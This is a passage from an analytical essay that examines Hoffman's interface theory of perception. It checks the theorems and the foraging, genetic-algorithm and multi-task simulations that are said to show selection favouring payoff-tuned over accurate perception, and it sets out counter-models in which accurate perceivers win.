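| Permutation group | Rearrangements of objects | 2n + n!, when m = n | 0.056% |
| Cyclic group | Rotations and shifts | The greatest common divisor of m and n | 0.00000015% |
| Measurable space | Events that have probabilities | At most mᵏ⁻¹ + (m/(m − 1))ᵏ⁻¹(m − 1)ⁿ, for k groups of states | At most 59%, for two groups |

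The permutation group of a set contains every possible rearrangement of its members. A payoff function preserves this group if each rearrangement of the world states matches a single rearrangement of the payoffs. Suppose states A and B are worth 5 and state C is worth 2, and we swap B and C. A stays where it is, so the matching rearrangement of payoffs must keep 5 as 5. But C has replaced B, so the same rearrangement must also change 5 to 2, which is impossible. The only payoff functions that preserve the group are those that give every state a different payoff or give all states the same one.

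Prakash and colleagues conclude from this that people do not perceive symmetry accurately. However, the theorem covers all n! rearrangements, whereas the bilateral symmetry of an animal or a leaf involves only one, the swap of left and right. A fruit is as nourishing as its mirror image, so that swap leaves the payoff from eating it unchanged, even if other rearrangements would change it.

In a cyclic group, repeating one step eventually leads back to the start, as when someone turns a dial through twelve positions. A payoff function preserves this structure if the dial's starting position has the lowest payoff level, which counts as zero, and every step of the dial moves the payoff up by the same number of levels. The payoff levels must also form a circle, with the lowest coming straight after the highest. With four positions and four levels, four functions preserve the structure, one for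 each step size from 0 to 3. With n positions and m levels, where n and m have no common factor greater than 1, the only function that does so gives every position the lowest payoff. This is an odd test for payoffs, since the best outcome is not next to the worst. An organism's payoffs could fail it just because they have a top and a bottom, so failure is weak evidence about whether the organism can perceive rotation.

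A measurable space specifies which groups of states can be assigned probabilities. Suppose four states form two groups, wet and dry, and each state has a high or low payoff. A payoff function preserves this structure if all states within a group have the same payoff, because the probability of a high payoff then follows from the probabilities of wet and dry. Four of the 16 possible functions do this. If the number of payoff levels is fixed, the share of functions that preserve the structure approaches zero for most groupings as the number of states grows.

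The probability that a payoff function preserves the structure of a measurable space need not go to zero if the number of payoff levels grows as fast as the number of states. In a remark in their appendix, Prakash and colleagues find that their upper limit on this probability then approaches about 58%, partly because a function can preserve the structure simply by never using a particular payoff level. The abstract's claim that all four probabilities go to zero as the numbers of states and payoff values increase is therefore too strong for measurable spaces.

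### Smooth payoffs

Prakash and colleagues turn these shares into probabilities by treating every admissible payoff function as equally likely. But real payoffs probably change gradually with quantities such as water.

In *Fitness surfaces and searches*, Felsenstein and English (2015) argue that fitness is smooth, in response to William Dembski's claim that evolution's success is evidence of a designer. If fitness were random, changing one letter of a DNA sequence would be as disruptive as changing all of them. They argue that real fitness is much smoother because distant things interact only weakly in ordinary physics. Their subject is the fitness of genotypes, but the same reasoning applies to payoffs from quantities such as water or heat.

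Prakash and colleagues say they know of no argument for accurate perception based on constraints from physics and biochemistry, but smoothness could supply one. They already exclude payoff functions that never reach the top payoff, arguing that selection could hardly work with some of them, so it seems fair to exclude other functions that no organism would face.

Suppose payoff can change by at most one level between neighbouring states. With four states and four levels, 20 of the 68 possible payoff functions never decrease, or 29%. With 10 states and 10 levels, 2,816 of 136,946 never decrease, or about 2%. That 2% is more than 2,000 times the share without the restriction.

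Even this share shrinks towards zero as states are added, because the payoff can change direction at each new state. Real payoffs don't behave like this. Measuring water to the nearest litre instead of the nearest ten litres adds states, but it doesn't add peaks to the payoff curve. In taking the limit, the theorems in effect assume that the payoff function becomes more irregular as the description of the world becomes finer.

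A smooth payoff curve can still fail to preserve order, as the one for water does. Whether the peak matters depends partly on the amounts the organism encounters. If payoff peaks at 50 units but no territory holds more than 40, more water is always better in practice.

Counts like these also depend on how one defines a separate case. *When Does Less Information Pay?*, a preprint by Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), compares all the ways of grouping four world states. The less informative of two groupings allows the higher payoff in 8.2% of comparisons if each grouping counts once, and in 6.4% if a grouping counts again for every combination of sensory filter and capacity that can produce it. The preprint studies encodings rather than payoff functions, but the same caution applies to both.

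### Payoffs that nearly preserve order

Perception could also be accurate enough if payoffs preserved order only approximately. Suppose payoff equals the quantity of water up to 90 units and then falls by 1 for each further unit, reaching 80 at a quantity of 100. This function fails the test for order, but of the 5,050 pairs of whole-number quantities from 0 to 100, it puts only 100 in the wrong order and ties another 10. An organism tuned to this payoff would confuse some of the larger quantities and get the rest right.

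In response to this objection, Prakash and colleagues argue that a payoff function close to preserving a real structure is also close to preserving countless structures that aren't in the world. Selection would push perception towards all of these equally, so there is no reason to expect perception to end up near the truth in particular.

This reply doesn't work well for orders. Any order that disagrees with the payoffs on 2% of pairs can disagree with the real order on only about 4%, so false orders close to the payoffs are also nearly true. The organism still gets about 98% of pairs right, even if its percepts also resemble something else.

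The reply is stronger when the alternatives are structures of a different kind. Payoffs alone may not reveal whether the world contains quantities of water at all, or something quite different that yields the same payoffs. Counting payoff functions cannot settle whether perception represents the right kinds of things either. *Interfacing consciousness* cites the 2020 theorems in arguing that, when someone sees an apple, the probability that an apple is really there is "almost certainly zero". But the theorems assume that the world has a certain structure and establish how many payoff functions preserve it, so they give no probability that the structure is absent.

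Requiring only approximate order doesn't help when payoff peaks in the middle of the range. On a scale from 0 to 100, a payoff that peaks at 50 and falls equally steeply on both sides gets the order of about half of all pairs wrong. But if the peak is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, it will be within 10 units of one end in about a fifth of cases, and the payoffs will then match either the rising or the falling order on about 98% of pairs or better. Dividing the scale more finely barely changes that fifth, so under this assumption the probability of approximately preserving order doesn't go to zero. The assumption about where peaks fall is arbitrary, but so is counting every payoff function equally.

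### One perceiver with several payoffs

Each payoff function that Prakash and colleagues count is for one organism, in one bodily condition, taking one type of action. But an animal uses much the same eyes whether it is hungry or thirsty and whatever it is about to do. For example, a nearly dry territory and a flooded one may be equally bad places to settle, but digging for water helps only in the first and climbing to higher ground only in the second. An animal that perceived the two territories as the same would sometimes choose the wrong action.

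Two payoff functions can together distinguish every world state even when neither preserves order. Suppose one payoff peaks at 50 units of water and another at 30, and each falls by 1 for every unit away from its peak. Quantities of 40 and 60 give the same payoff on the first function but different payoffs on the second, because 40 is closer to 30 than 60 is. No two quantities give the same payoff on both functions. An encoding that predicts both payoffs exactly must therefore distinguish every quantity, although it could still label the quantities in any order. Martínez offers a family of counterexamples to Hoffman's theory in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a proof that the simplest ecologically veridical encoding keeps exactly the distinctions its tasks require.

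Random payoffs would make it more necessary to distinguish between states of the world. If payoff functions were drawn at random from all those with 10 levels, two states would have the same payoff on one function a tenth of the time, but on all of five functions only once in 100,000. An animal with five such needs and one fixed encoding would have to tell almost all states apart to predict its payoffs exactly. The assumption that makes one payoff function so unlikely to preserve order also makes it unlikely that an animal with several needs could ignore many differences in the world and still predict its payoffs exactly.

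## Simulations in which accurate perceivers die out

The theorems about payoff functions do not model competition between organisms. In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) simulated a series of foraging games between accurate perceivers and simpler ones, and the accurate ones often died out. The reasons differ from game to game and matter more than the number of extinctions.

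### A coarse perceiver that chooses first

In the first game, members of an infinite population meet in random pairs. Each pair faces three territories, each holding between 1 and 100 units of food, with every quantity equally likely. The players choose in turn, as in the Fitness Beats Truth game. Payoff equals the quantity of food, so it is monotonic.

One type of player, the exact perceiver, has a different percept for each of the 100 quantities. Mark and colleagues call it "truth", but it differs from the later theorem's Truth strategy, which works from a single best guess. The exact perceiver's rival, the two-colour perceiver, sees green for quantities above some boundary and red for the rest. It takes a green territory if there is one and otherwise picks at random.

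Mark and colleagues penalise accuracy in two ways. Seeing more takes time, so the two-colour perceiver always chooses first when the two types meet. It also takes energy, so they deduct a fixed amount from each player's payoff for every bit it uses, a bit being the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. The two-colour perceiver uses one bit per territory, or 3 in all, while the exact perceiver uses about 6.6 per territory, or about 20 in all.

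This game is simple enough to solve with formulas. The best boundary for the two-colour perceiver turns out to be 100/√3, or about 58 units. With that boundary, the formulas give these average payoffs before any charge for energy:

| Player | Against a two-colour perceiver | Against an exact perceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Two-colour | 59.1 | 69.7 |
| Exact | 55.1 | 63.0 |

The two-colour perceiver scores higher against either opponent because it goes first, so it drives the exact perceiver extinct even with no energy penalty. If a coin toss decided the order instead, the exact perceiver would average 65.3 against a two-colour opponent and 63.0 against an exact one, while the two-colour perceiver would average 59.1 and 57.2 against the same opponents. The exact perceiver would then win if the energy penalty were small enough.

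The winner in this game is also accurate in one sense. Every quantity it sees as green is larger than every quantity it sees as red, so the two colours preserve the order of the quantities. Mark and colleagues accept this and classify the two-colour perceiver as a critical realist. The game shows that selection can remove detail from perception, which few vision scientists would deny.

Mark and colleagues then made the world more complex and randomised which perceiver chose first. In one version, they added water to each territory, which the two-colour perceiver cannot see, in amounts unrelated to the food. The exact perceiver now survived as long as its energy use stayed below about 6.8% of its expected payoff. It did worse when the resources were correlated, because seeing only food then also gives a perceiver information about the other resources. With seven territories and four resources,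 the highest energy use at which the exact perceiver could still win fell from 11.6% of its payoff with no correlation to about 1% with perfect correlation.

Mark and colleagues conclude that simple perceivers keep their advantage as complexity increases. In their simulations, each bit of information reduced a perceiver's payoff, and the largest deduction per bit at which the exact perceiver could still win rose until there were eight territories, then declined. However, the total share of its payoff that it could lose to information and still win was larger with thirty territories (18.8%) than with eight (about 10%). Accuracy was worth more of its payoff in the more complex world, but that share was spread over nearly four times as many bits.

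The exact perceiver also measures resources much more precisely than is useful. Mark and colleagues tested perceivers with evenly spaced boundaries in a game with three territories and two resources. They found no further gain in payoff beyond about 10 boundaries, even when nothing was deducted for information. Ten boundaries give eleven percepts, which need about 3.5 bits per reading, roughly half of what the exact perceiver uses.

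### A payoff that peaks in the middle

None of these games tests Hoffman's main claim, that selection favours percepts that don't even preserve order. To test it, Mark and colleagues used a payoff that follows a bell curve, with its peak at 50 units and a standard deviation of 20. Three types of perceiver competed for three territories with one resource each.

The exact perceiver again had 100 percepts. An ordered perceiver had three colours, each covering one unbroken range of quantities. A payoff-tuned perceiver also had three colours but spread them over five ranges around the peak, much like the payoff-tuned encoding in the earlier water example.

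With a curved payoff, a perceiver that sees the quantity must also know what each quantity is worth. Mark and colleagues therefore deducted from the payoff for storing this information as well, at a tenth of the rate for a perceived bit. The table gives each perceiver's average payoff against an exact opponent at three levels of deduction. The percentages are the exact perceiver's total deduction as a share of its expected payoff.

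| Perceiver | Free information | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 63.4 | 62.8 | 57.0 |
| Payoff-tuned, three colours | 60.8 | 60.8 | 60.4 |
| Ordered, three colours | 58.1 | 58.1 | 57.7 |

When gathering information carries no penalty, the exact perceiver wins even though the payoff has a peak. It knows the payoff of every quantity, so it can choose the one nearest the peak. More generally, a perceiver can ignore distinctions it doesn't need. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues prove for their small model that merging percepts never raises the best possible payoff, before any penalty for information is subtracted.

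The payoff-tuned perceiver drives the exact and ordered perceivers extinct once exact perception uses up more than a certain share of the exact perceiver's payoff. This threshold is a little over 4%, but it falls to 2.8% with 30 territories and to 0.5% with three territories that each hold 30 resources. If payoff-tuned perceivers are present at the start, the ordered perceiver dies out whatever the share. Without them, the ordered perceiver replaces the exact perceiver at a threshold between 9% and 10%.

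In the basic version of this game, the exact perceiver is penalised mostly for storing payoffs rather than for perceiving. The paper's formula penalises it for the equivalent of about 86 perceived bits, compared with about 5 for each of the three-colour perceivers. Seeing the territories accounts for only 20 of the 86, and storing a list of 100 separate payoffs accounts for the other 66. If storage carried no penalty for any perceiver, the exact perceiver could withstand a penalty per bit about five times as high before it lost. A real animal might not need such a list, since two numbers, the position of the peak and the width of the curve, describe this payoff completely.

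The contest also omits perceivers with more than 3 but fewer than 100 percepts. A rough calculation from the same payoff curve and cost formula suggests that, at the 10% price level, an ordered perceiver with ten colours, each covering a tenth of the range, would earn about one point more than the three-colour payoff-tuned perceiver, even after the deduction for its extra information. A payoff-tuned perceiver with five colours could make the same choices by giving one colour to each pair of equally good ranges, and it would score about 0.4 points more than the ten-colour perceiver because it uses less information. Payoff-tuned percepts therefore still have an advantage, but it is much smaller than the 2.7 points that separate the two three-colour perceivers.

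In his later handbook chapter, Hoffman describes the results more strongly. He writes that accurate perceptions "never outcompete" equally complex ones tuned to fitness, and that the Fitness Beats Truth theorem now supports this finding. If "equally complex" means having the same number of percepts, the claim is close to true by definition. The possible ways of grouping quantities include all the ordered ones, so the best unrestricted grouping must yield at least as much fitness as the best ordered grouping.

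When payoff only rises with quantity, an ordered grouping earns the highest payoff, and the two kinds of perceiver no longer conflict. Payoff still affects where the boundaries go. Evenly spaced boundaries give the best estimate of the quantity, but Mark and colleagues found that the boundaries with the highest payoff are closer together towards the high end of the scale, where the territories worth choosing are.

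In 2010 Mark and colleagues made a more cautious claim than the one in Hoffman's handbook chapter. They wrote that selection *can* drive accurate perception to extinction, not that it always does, and they said their finding might be an artifact of their particular simulations. They thought the most interesting contests still to be run were between ordered and payoff-tuned perceivers.

### Encodings that evolved

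Mark and colleagues designed their perceivers by hand, so their games cannot show whether selection would produce payoff-tuned encodings. Hoffman, Singh and Mark addressed this question in *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?* with a genetic algorithm, the kind of breeding simulation described earlier.

The simulations started from an example by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. A simulated robot called Robby lives on a walled grid of 10 by 10 squares, some of which contain a soda can. Robby sees only its own square and the four next to it, and each of the five can be empty, hold a can or be a wall. That allows at most 243 percepts. For each percept, one gene specifies one of seven actions, such as stepping north or picking up a can. Robby gains 10 points for picking up a can, loses 1 for trying to pick one up where there is none, and loses 5 for walking into a wall.

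Mitchell began with 200 robots whose genes were random. Each robot made 100 foraging trips of 200 actions, and its average score was its fitness. Fitter robots were more likely to become parents. The program cut two parents' strings of genes at a random point, swapped the pieces to make two children and occasionally replaced a gene with a random value. After 1,000 generations, the robots foraged very effectively. But every robot saw the contents of its five squares correctly, so only their actions had evolved.

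Hoffman and his co-authors replaced the cans with water, in whole quantities from 0 to 10. The payoffs were, in order, 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0. Robby now saw only whether a square looked red or green, not how much water it held. Eleven extra genes, one for each quantity, determined the colour, so 2,048 encodings were possible. These genes evolved together with the genes for actions.

After 500 generations, the robots foraged well and used one of two encodings. In one, the quantities 0, 1, 9 and 10 looked red and the rest green. In the other, the colours were reversed. Which colour marked the good squares was an accident, since either served equally well. (The published description at one point has the robots drinking from the colour that marks the poor squares, which must be a slip.)

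The evolved encodings fit the payoffs well. Squares of the good colour are worth 6.6 points on average and squares of the other colour 0.5. The best ordered two-colour encoding separates quantities of 0 to 2 from the rest, and its better colour is worth only 5.5 points on average. The payoff-tuned encoding evolved from a random start, with no penalty for information.

Two colours cannot mark the middle range, where payoff peaks, and also keep the quantities in order, because a perceiver needs at least three percepts to distinguish too little, enough and too much. With a third colour, Robby could see quantities of 0 and 1 as red, 2 to 8 as green, and 9 and 10 as blue. It could then drink from the same squares as the evolved robots while preserving the order of the quantities. Hoffman and his co-authors limited Robby to two colours, and it could not evolve a third. Within that limit, the experiment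 shows that selection favours using scarce percepts to distinguish payoffs.

In a second experiment, Robby could also evolve not to see in some directions, and it lost fitness points for each direction it could see. It could now turn left or right, which used one of its 200 actions. As the penalty for seeing increased, the robots evolved to look in fewer directions. This is again the effect of penalising information, but here the amount the robots saw evolved, whereas Mark and colleagues had fixed it in advance.

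Hoffman and colleagues also conclude that an organism can act effectively in a world whose structure it does not perceive, since Robby forages well on a two-dimensional grid without any idea that the grid exists. This holds for Robby, which only reacts to the five squares around it. But Robby never has to plan a route or return to a place it has left, tasks for which a map of the grid would be useful.

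### Mistaken beliefs that help neighbours cooperate

Inaccurate perception can also evolve when gathering information doesn't reduce an agent's payoff and the number of percepts isn't limited. Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014), in *Evolving useful delusions*, studied agents that play the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their version, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. When only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets −0.3 and the defector 1.3 in what they call a friendly world, and −0.9 and 1.9 in a more competitive one.

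Each simulation had 500 agents on a random network in which each agent had three neighbours. The agents did not know the true values of the two payoffs when only one of two partners cooperated. Each agent inherited its beliefs about these payoffs from its parent, but in 5% of births the child's beliefs differed from the parent's by a random amount of up to 0.1 for each payoff. During its life, an agent learned from experience how often its partners cooperated. It then chose the action it believed was better, but a tenth of the time it did the opposite.

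In every cycle, a random tenth of the agents died and their neighbours competed to fill the empty places with offspring. The *true* payoffs determined who was likely to win, so false beliefs could survive only if they caused successful behaviour.

After 2,000 cycles, most agents in the competitive world had evolved roughly correct beliefs, but none in the friendly world had. Most agents in the friendly world believed they were playing a game in which cooperation was the only sensible choice, and they cooperated far more than those in the competitive world.

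The model imposed no penalty for accuracy, and an agent that came to see the true payoffs would have gained at first. In the friendly world, where its neighbours cooperated, it could have defected and earned 1.3 from each of them instead of 1. The gain wouldn't last, because its offspring settle beside it. If they inherit the correct belief and defect too, they are all soon surrounded by defectors, who earn nothing from one another. This result requires the network. Kaznatcheev and colleagues say that cooperation will not emerge in the Prisoner's dilemma if agents interact without such structure.

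They present their result as support for the interface theory. It supports the general point that selection favours beliefs for the behaviour they produce, whether or not they are true. But the winners in the foraging games are well informed about their own payoffs, while these agents are wrong about theirs. If selection always tuned internal states to individual payoff, agents in the friendly world should have evolved to know that defection had the higher payoff.

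It is also debatable whether the agents misperceive anything, since they observe their partners' actions correctly. Kaznatcheev and colleagues acknowledge that the inherited numbers could represent emotional biases, such as a dislike of inequality, rather than misperceptions. An agent that knew the true payoffs and cared about its neighbours could behave the same way. The model has no separate gene for caring, so selection could favour cooperation mainly by changing what agents believe.

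In another test, Kaznatcheev and colleagues used agents that knew the true payoffs but, when estimating how a partner would act, also counted what they themselves would have done in the partner's place. This bias produced cooperation too, though less than false beliefs about payoffs did. So even in this model, agents can know the true payoffs and still cooperate if they are biased in some other way.

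### Which conditions are choices of the modeller

Some penalty for using information is realistic. Mark and colleagues point out that neurons can save time by working in parallel, but each additional neuron needs energy, so an organism can save time or energy but not both. However, they did not measure the size of the penalty in any animal, and in the three-territory game with a peaked payoff, the winner depends on whether the exact perceiver's penalty is above or below about 4%. They also chose to let the simpler perceiver pick first, and to apply a penalty for storing a separate payoff for every quantity.

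The programmer also chooses the number of percepts, which matters most when payoff is highest at intermediate quantities. Such a peak is the least arbitrary of these conditions, since many real payoffs have one. With a peak, order-preserving perceivers lose if they have too few percepts to mark both sides of it, or if the burden of extra percepts outweighs their benefit. Social interaction has its effect only if agents deal repeatedly with neighbours who are likely to be relatives and cooperating doesn't reduce an agent's own payoff too much.

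All the foraging games also give the organism one fixed payoff function and the same kind of environment in every generation. Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, object to the constant environment and argue that partly accurate perception has an advantage when the environment changes. Berke and colleagues dropped the assumption of one fixed payoff function and got the opposite result to Hoffman's group.

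Other researchers would find it hard to check the early simulations by rerunning them. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues originally set out to reproduce some of them, but report in a 2026 preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, that they could not find a single executable package that would reproduce them exactly. They say this applies only to the older material, and note that Berke and colleagues did publish their code and data.

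A reader can check parts of the 2010 paper without any code. Hoffman and colleagues give the formulas for the first game, and in the peaked game, the exact perceiver's payoff of 63.4 against its own kind can be calculated from the bell curve with ordinary calculus. The genetic algorithm is harder to check because they do not give the mutation rate or the number of runs. Without the number of runs, a reader cannot tell how reliably selection produces the two encodings they describe.

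## Models in which accurate perceivers win

Critics of the interface theory have altered the conditions of the foraging games one at a time. Depending on the model, an animal has to correct an imbalance in its own body, combine two senses, survive a change in its surroundings or use the same perceptual system for many goals. In each case, a perceiver tuned to a single payoff does badly, and one that keeps more information about the world does better. The models differ a good deal in how accurate the better perceiver has to be.

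### Too little or too much

Hoffman's group expects payoffs to peak at intermediate quantities because bodies must keep salt, water and heat within narrow limits. *Probing the interface theory of perception* (Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, 2015) quotes and answers an objection by the vision scientist Barton Anderson, who draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He argues that an animal can keep its salt within limits only if it can tell whether it has too little or too much. Otherwise it has to guess, like the animal in the earlier example that couldn't tell whether to dig for water or climb to higher ground.

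In an invented example, the salt level in an animal's body ranges from 0 to 100. The payoff is 100 at a level of 50 and falls linearly to 0 at either end. The animal can eat something salty, which raises the level by 10, or drink, which lowers it by 10. At a level of 10, the payoff is 20. Eating salt raises the payoff to 40, while drinking reduces it to 0. At a level of 90, the payoff is also 20, but drinking raises it to 40 and eating salt reduces it to 0.

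Under a payoff-tuned encoding like the earlier one for water, levels of 10 and 90 both look red. If the two levels are equally common, an animal that sees red and picks a remedy without knowing which level it faces gets a payoff of 40 half the time and 0 otherwise. Its average is 20, the same as before it acted. An animal with an ordered encoding always gets 40.

Hoffman and his co-authors reply that the animal can find the right remedy by trial and error, carrying on if the payoff improves and switching if it doesn't. They compare this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, sometimes without observing the state of the world that produced them. They add that the value of a food depends on more vitamins, minerals and amino acids than any animal could track, yet an animal can still learn that eggs are good to eat and poison ivy isn't.

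Trial and error works in the example. If the animal at level 10 eats salt, it sees the next colour instead of red and knows to continue. If it drinks, it still sees red and should switch. So Anderson is wrong if he means that an animal can't regulate itself without perceiving the quantity. But half of the animals start with the wrong remedy, which here gives them a payoff of 0. Selection would favour an animal that could skip the trial, unless the extra percept used too much energy. And once the trial is over, the animal can tell which side of the ideal it is on from its memory of the trial and the colour it now sees, so it has the information that its senses left out.

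Anderson also distinguishes adaptation over generations from adjustment within a lifetime, and thinks that only the first should tune perception directly to payoff. Hoffman and colleagues answer that they know of no theorem that makes the time scale matter. They cite megapodes, birds whose chicks live independently from the day they hatch and regulate their bodies with inherited senses. The chicks show that an animal needn't learn these perceptions during its life. The example doesn't settle the point in dispute, which is whether the inherited perceptions track payoff or quantity.

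Anderson also counts sensations such as loudness against the interface theory, because they rise steadily with a physical quantity. Hoffman and his co-authors reply that the theory predicts this. They regard physical measurement as an extension of the human interface, so a law linking loudness to sound pressure links two descriptions of that interface. That would explain why instruments and senses agree, but not why a sensation such as warmth does not follow its payoff, which rises to a peak and then falls.

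In the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, Hummel similarly complains that the simulations confuse perception with behaviour, because in them what an organism sees determines what it does. He has also called their accurate perceivers straw men. Hoffman's group replies in the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception* that its simulations rest on an exhaustive classification of definitions of "veridical", and that no perceiver that meets any of these definitions can compete with an interface sufficiently tuned to fitness. However, the classification covers the possible encodings, not the circumstances in which an animal might use them.

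### Combining two senses

Martínez separates perception from action in a model similar to Hoffman's. One part of the animal, the sender, senses a quantity between 0 and 1 and turns it into one of four colours. Another part, the receiver, gets the colours of three resources and picks one of the resources. One can think of the sender as the visual cortex and the receiver as the motor cortex.

He begins by reproducing Hoffman's result. Payoff follows a bell curve centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15 and a maximum of 1. The receiver always takes the resource whose colour ranks highest, and chooses at random between resources of the same colour. The best ordered encoding he finds earns 0.48 on average, and the best encoding of any kind, which is tuned to payoff, earns 0.67.

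He then adds a second source of information, modelled on bark beetles, which choose a breeding tree by its smell and bark colour. The sender encodes only the strength of the odour. Payoff follows a bell curve over odour strength, peaking at 0.2 on dark bark and 0.8 on light bark. Dark and light bark are equally common, and the receiver knows the bark colour through another sense.

An odour of 0.2 is worth 1 on dark bark and almost nothing on light bark, and the reverse is true for an odour of 0.8. Averaged over both kinds of bark, the two odours are worth the same. A sender tuned to average usefulness therefore gives them the same colour, and the receiver can't tell them apart even though it knows the bark. This encoding has a payoff of 0.44. An encoding tuned only to light bark does worse, at 0.40, because it fails on dark bark. The best encoding in Martínez's comparison is an ordered one,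 whose receiver takes the lowest colour on dark bark and the highest on light bark. He reports a payoff of 0.66 for it, about 50% more than the best interface.

The sender does best to pass on something about the odour itself because it lacks the facts to judge usefulness. Martínez calls the two pieces of information synergistic, meaning that either one alone predicts usefulness poorly but both together predict it well. He finds that the ordered encoding does better once the two peaks are more than about one standard deviation apart. When they are closer, the bark hardly matters and an interface does better again.

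Only the ordered encoding benefits from the flexible receiver in this comparison, though. The encoding tuned to light bark earns 0.40 with a receiver that ranks the colours in the same way on every tree. A receiver that knew what each colour was worth on each kind of bark could do much better with it. The payoffs below come from working out the game directly with such a receiver and Martínez's settings. (The ordered encoding comes out at 0.64 instead of his 0.66, which doesn't affect the argument.)

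| Encoding of odour, four colours | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Tuned to average payoff over both kinds of bark | 0.44 |
| Tuned to payoff on light bark only | 0.62 |
| Ordered | 0.64 |
| Separate colours for low and high odours, tuned to payoff within each half | 0.65 |

The encoding in the last row uses one colour for odours from 0.07 to 0.33, another for the rest of the lower half, and the mirror image of these in the upper half. This breaks the order, since odours of 0.05 and 0.4 look the same, yet the encoding does slightly better than the ordered one. In this game, then, it matters a lot to keep low odours apart from high ones, but hardly at all to preserve order beyond that.

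The result also depends on when the beetle combines the two senses. If it combined odour and bark before sorting them into colours, it could use all four colours to represent usefulness and earn about 0.66. Martínez's argument applies to animals that encode each sense separately and combine the results later. He cites hawkmoths and bark beetles as animals that act only when both smell and appearance are right, so combining the senses is itself common even in insects.

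In the beetle game, the ordered encoding earns far more than the one tuned to average usefulness, although both use the same four colours. Hoffman's claim that accurate perceptions never beat equally complex ones tuned to fitness therefore holds only if whichever encoding does best counts as tuned to fitness.

### A world that changes

Angelucci et al. illustrate the effect of a changing environment with sparrows that eat worms. Sparrows prefer big worms, so a mutation that makes worms smaller spreads, and a given number of worms is then worth less. A sparrow whose perception is tuned to the old payoffs keeps treating the old number as ideal, and selection may take generations to correct this. A sparrow that perceives the worms' size can move to a place with more worms or bigger ones.

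Suppose 50 worms are ideal for a sparrow and both 0 and 100 are worthless, so a payoff-tuned encoding shows both extremes as red. If the worms then shrink to half their size, 100 becomes the ideal number, and red covers both the best and the worst sites. The sparrow can learn a new value for red, but it still cannot distinguish a site with 100 worms from an empty one. A sparrow whose colours are ordered by number of worms only has to learn that the colour for the most worms is now the best. A change in the environment therefore has the same effect as adding a second task later.

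The formal version in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception* (Angelucci, Fano and colleagues, 2021) has two features of the environment that rise and fall over time, as *x* = *a* cos *t* and *y* = *b* cos *εt*. The true payoff is *x* + *y* − (*ab*/*I*) cos *t* cos *εt*, where *I* is a constant and the last term represents an interaction between the features. The interface perceiver's estimate is exactly right at time 0 and never changes. The critical realist tracks *x* and *y* and adds them, but ignores the interaction.

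With *a* = *b* = 10, *I* = 100 and *ε* = 0.8, the payoff starts at 19. The interface perceiver estimates it at 19 and the realist at 20. A quarter of the way through the cycle of *x*, the payoff has dropped to 3.1. The realist's estimate is then exactly right, while the interface perceiver still estimates 19. The realist's error never exceeds 1 with these numbers. Angelucci and colleagues state that the realist is closer at every moment after time 0, but that isn't quite true on their formulas. With these numbers, the interface perceiver is closer for about the first twentieth of the cycle, and again whenever both features return close to their starting values.

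Nothing that happens after time 0 affects the interface perceiver's estimate in this model, so it hardly perceives at all. The payoff-tuned foragers in the earlier simulations, by contrast, respond to the quantity in front of them. They are vulnerable when the payoff for a given quantity changes, as with the worms, and the oscillating model doesn't isolate that effect. It also compares the two perceivers' errors in estimating payoff but doesn't make them compete.

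A further model asks how much information is worth gathering. The environment has *N* features that matter to a species, and a population keeps track of *K* of them. In each generation, *f* harmful changes occur, and each reduces fitness by *w* on average unless the population has the relevant information. Gathering the information reduces fitness by *Kc*/(*N* − *K*), which rises steeply as *K* approaches *N*. The total loss per generation is

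*f*(1 − *K*/*N*)*w* + *Kc*/(*N* − *K*),

and it is smallest when *K* = *N*(1 − √(*c*/(*fw*))).

If *N* is 100 and *c* and *w* are both 1, the best number of features to track is 0 with one harmful change per generation, 50 with four, 80 with 25 and 90 with 100. With four changes per generation and a starting fitness of 120, a population that tracks nothing loses 4 units of fitness per generation and dies out after 30 generations. One that tracks 50 features loses 3 per generation and lasts for 40. One that tracks 90 loses 9.4 and dies out within 13, sooner than the population that tracks nothing.

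Angelucci and colleagues conclude that a dangerous, changeable environment favours critical realism. Populations in their model differ only in how much information they gather, so the model supports a claim about amounts of information. No rival population gathers the same amount but organises it around payoff. Every population must also decline, because the model includes only harmful changes and no mutations. Angelucci and colleagues describe the work as a sketch that needs development.

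### One encoding, many goals

Berke and colleagues simulated the evolution of a single encoding that had to serve many tasks. They based their simulations on those of Hoffman's group, which shared the details with them. As in the experiment with the robot Robby, each of 11 resource levels looks either red or green, which allows 2,048 encodings.

They count an encoding as veridical if every red level is lower than every green one, or every red level is higher. Five reds followed by six greens qualifies, but three reds, five greens and three more reds does not. They report 24 veridical encodings, but a direct count gives 22. There are ten places for the boundary and two ways to colour the sides, which gives 20, and two more encodings use a single colour. Either way, about 1% of encodings are veridical, so a random starting population contains very few and mutation seldom produces one.

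Each task has its own fitness function, which Berke and colleagues drew at random from the beta distributions, a family of curves over a fixed range. The peak was equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, and the width varied from broad to very narrow. They excluded monotonic functions because those already favour ordered encodings.

Berke and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 agents that went through 100 rounds per generation. In each round, the program picked a task and offered between 2 and 11 different resources. The agent knew the current fitness function, used it to work out whether red or green had the higher expected payoff, and took a resource of that colour. Agents left offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and each of the 11 colours in an offspring's encoding had a 0.1% chance of flipping. Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for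 each of nine different numbers of tasks.

With one task, a veridical encoding ended up as the most common in 8% of runs. In most of these runs, the peak lay near one end of the scale, so tuning to payoff happened to preserve order. The share was 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. In the runs with 2,000 tasks, 82% of the final agents split the scale as evenly as possible, with five levels in one colour and six in the other. Another 11% had the same encoding except that one level at an end of the scale was in the wrong colour.

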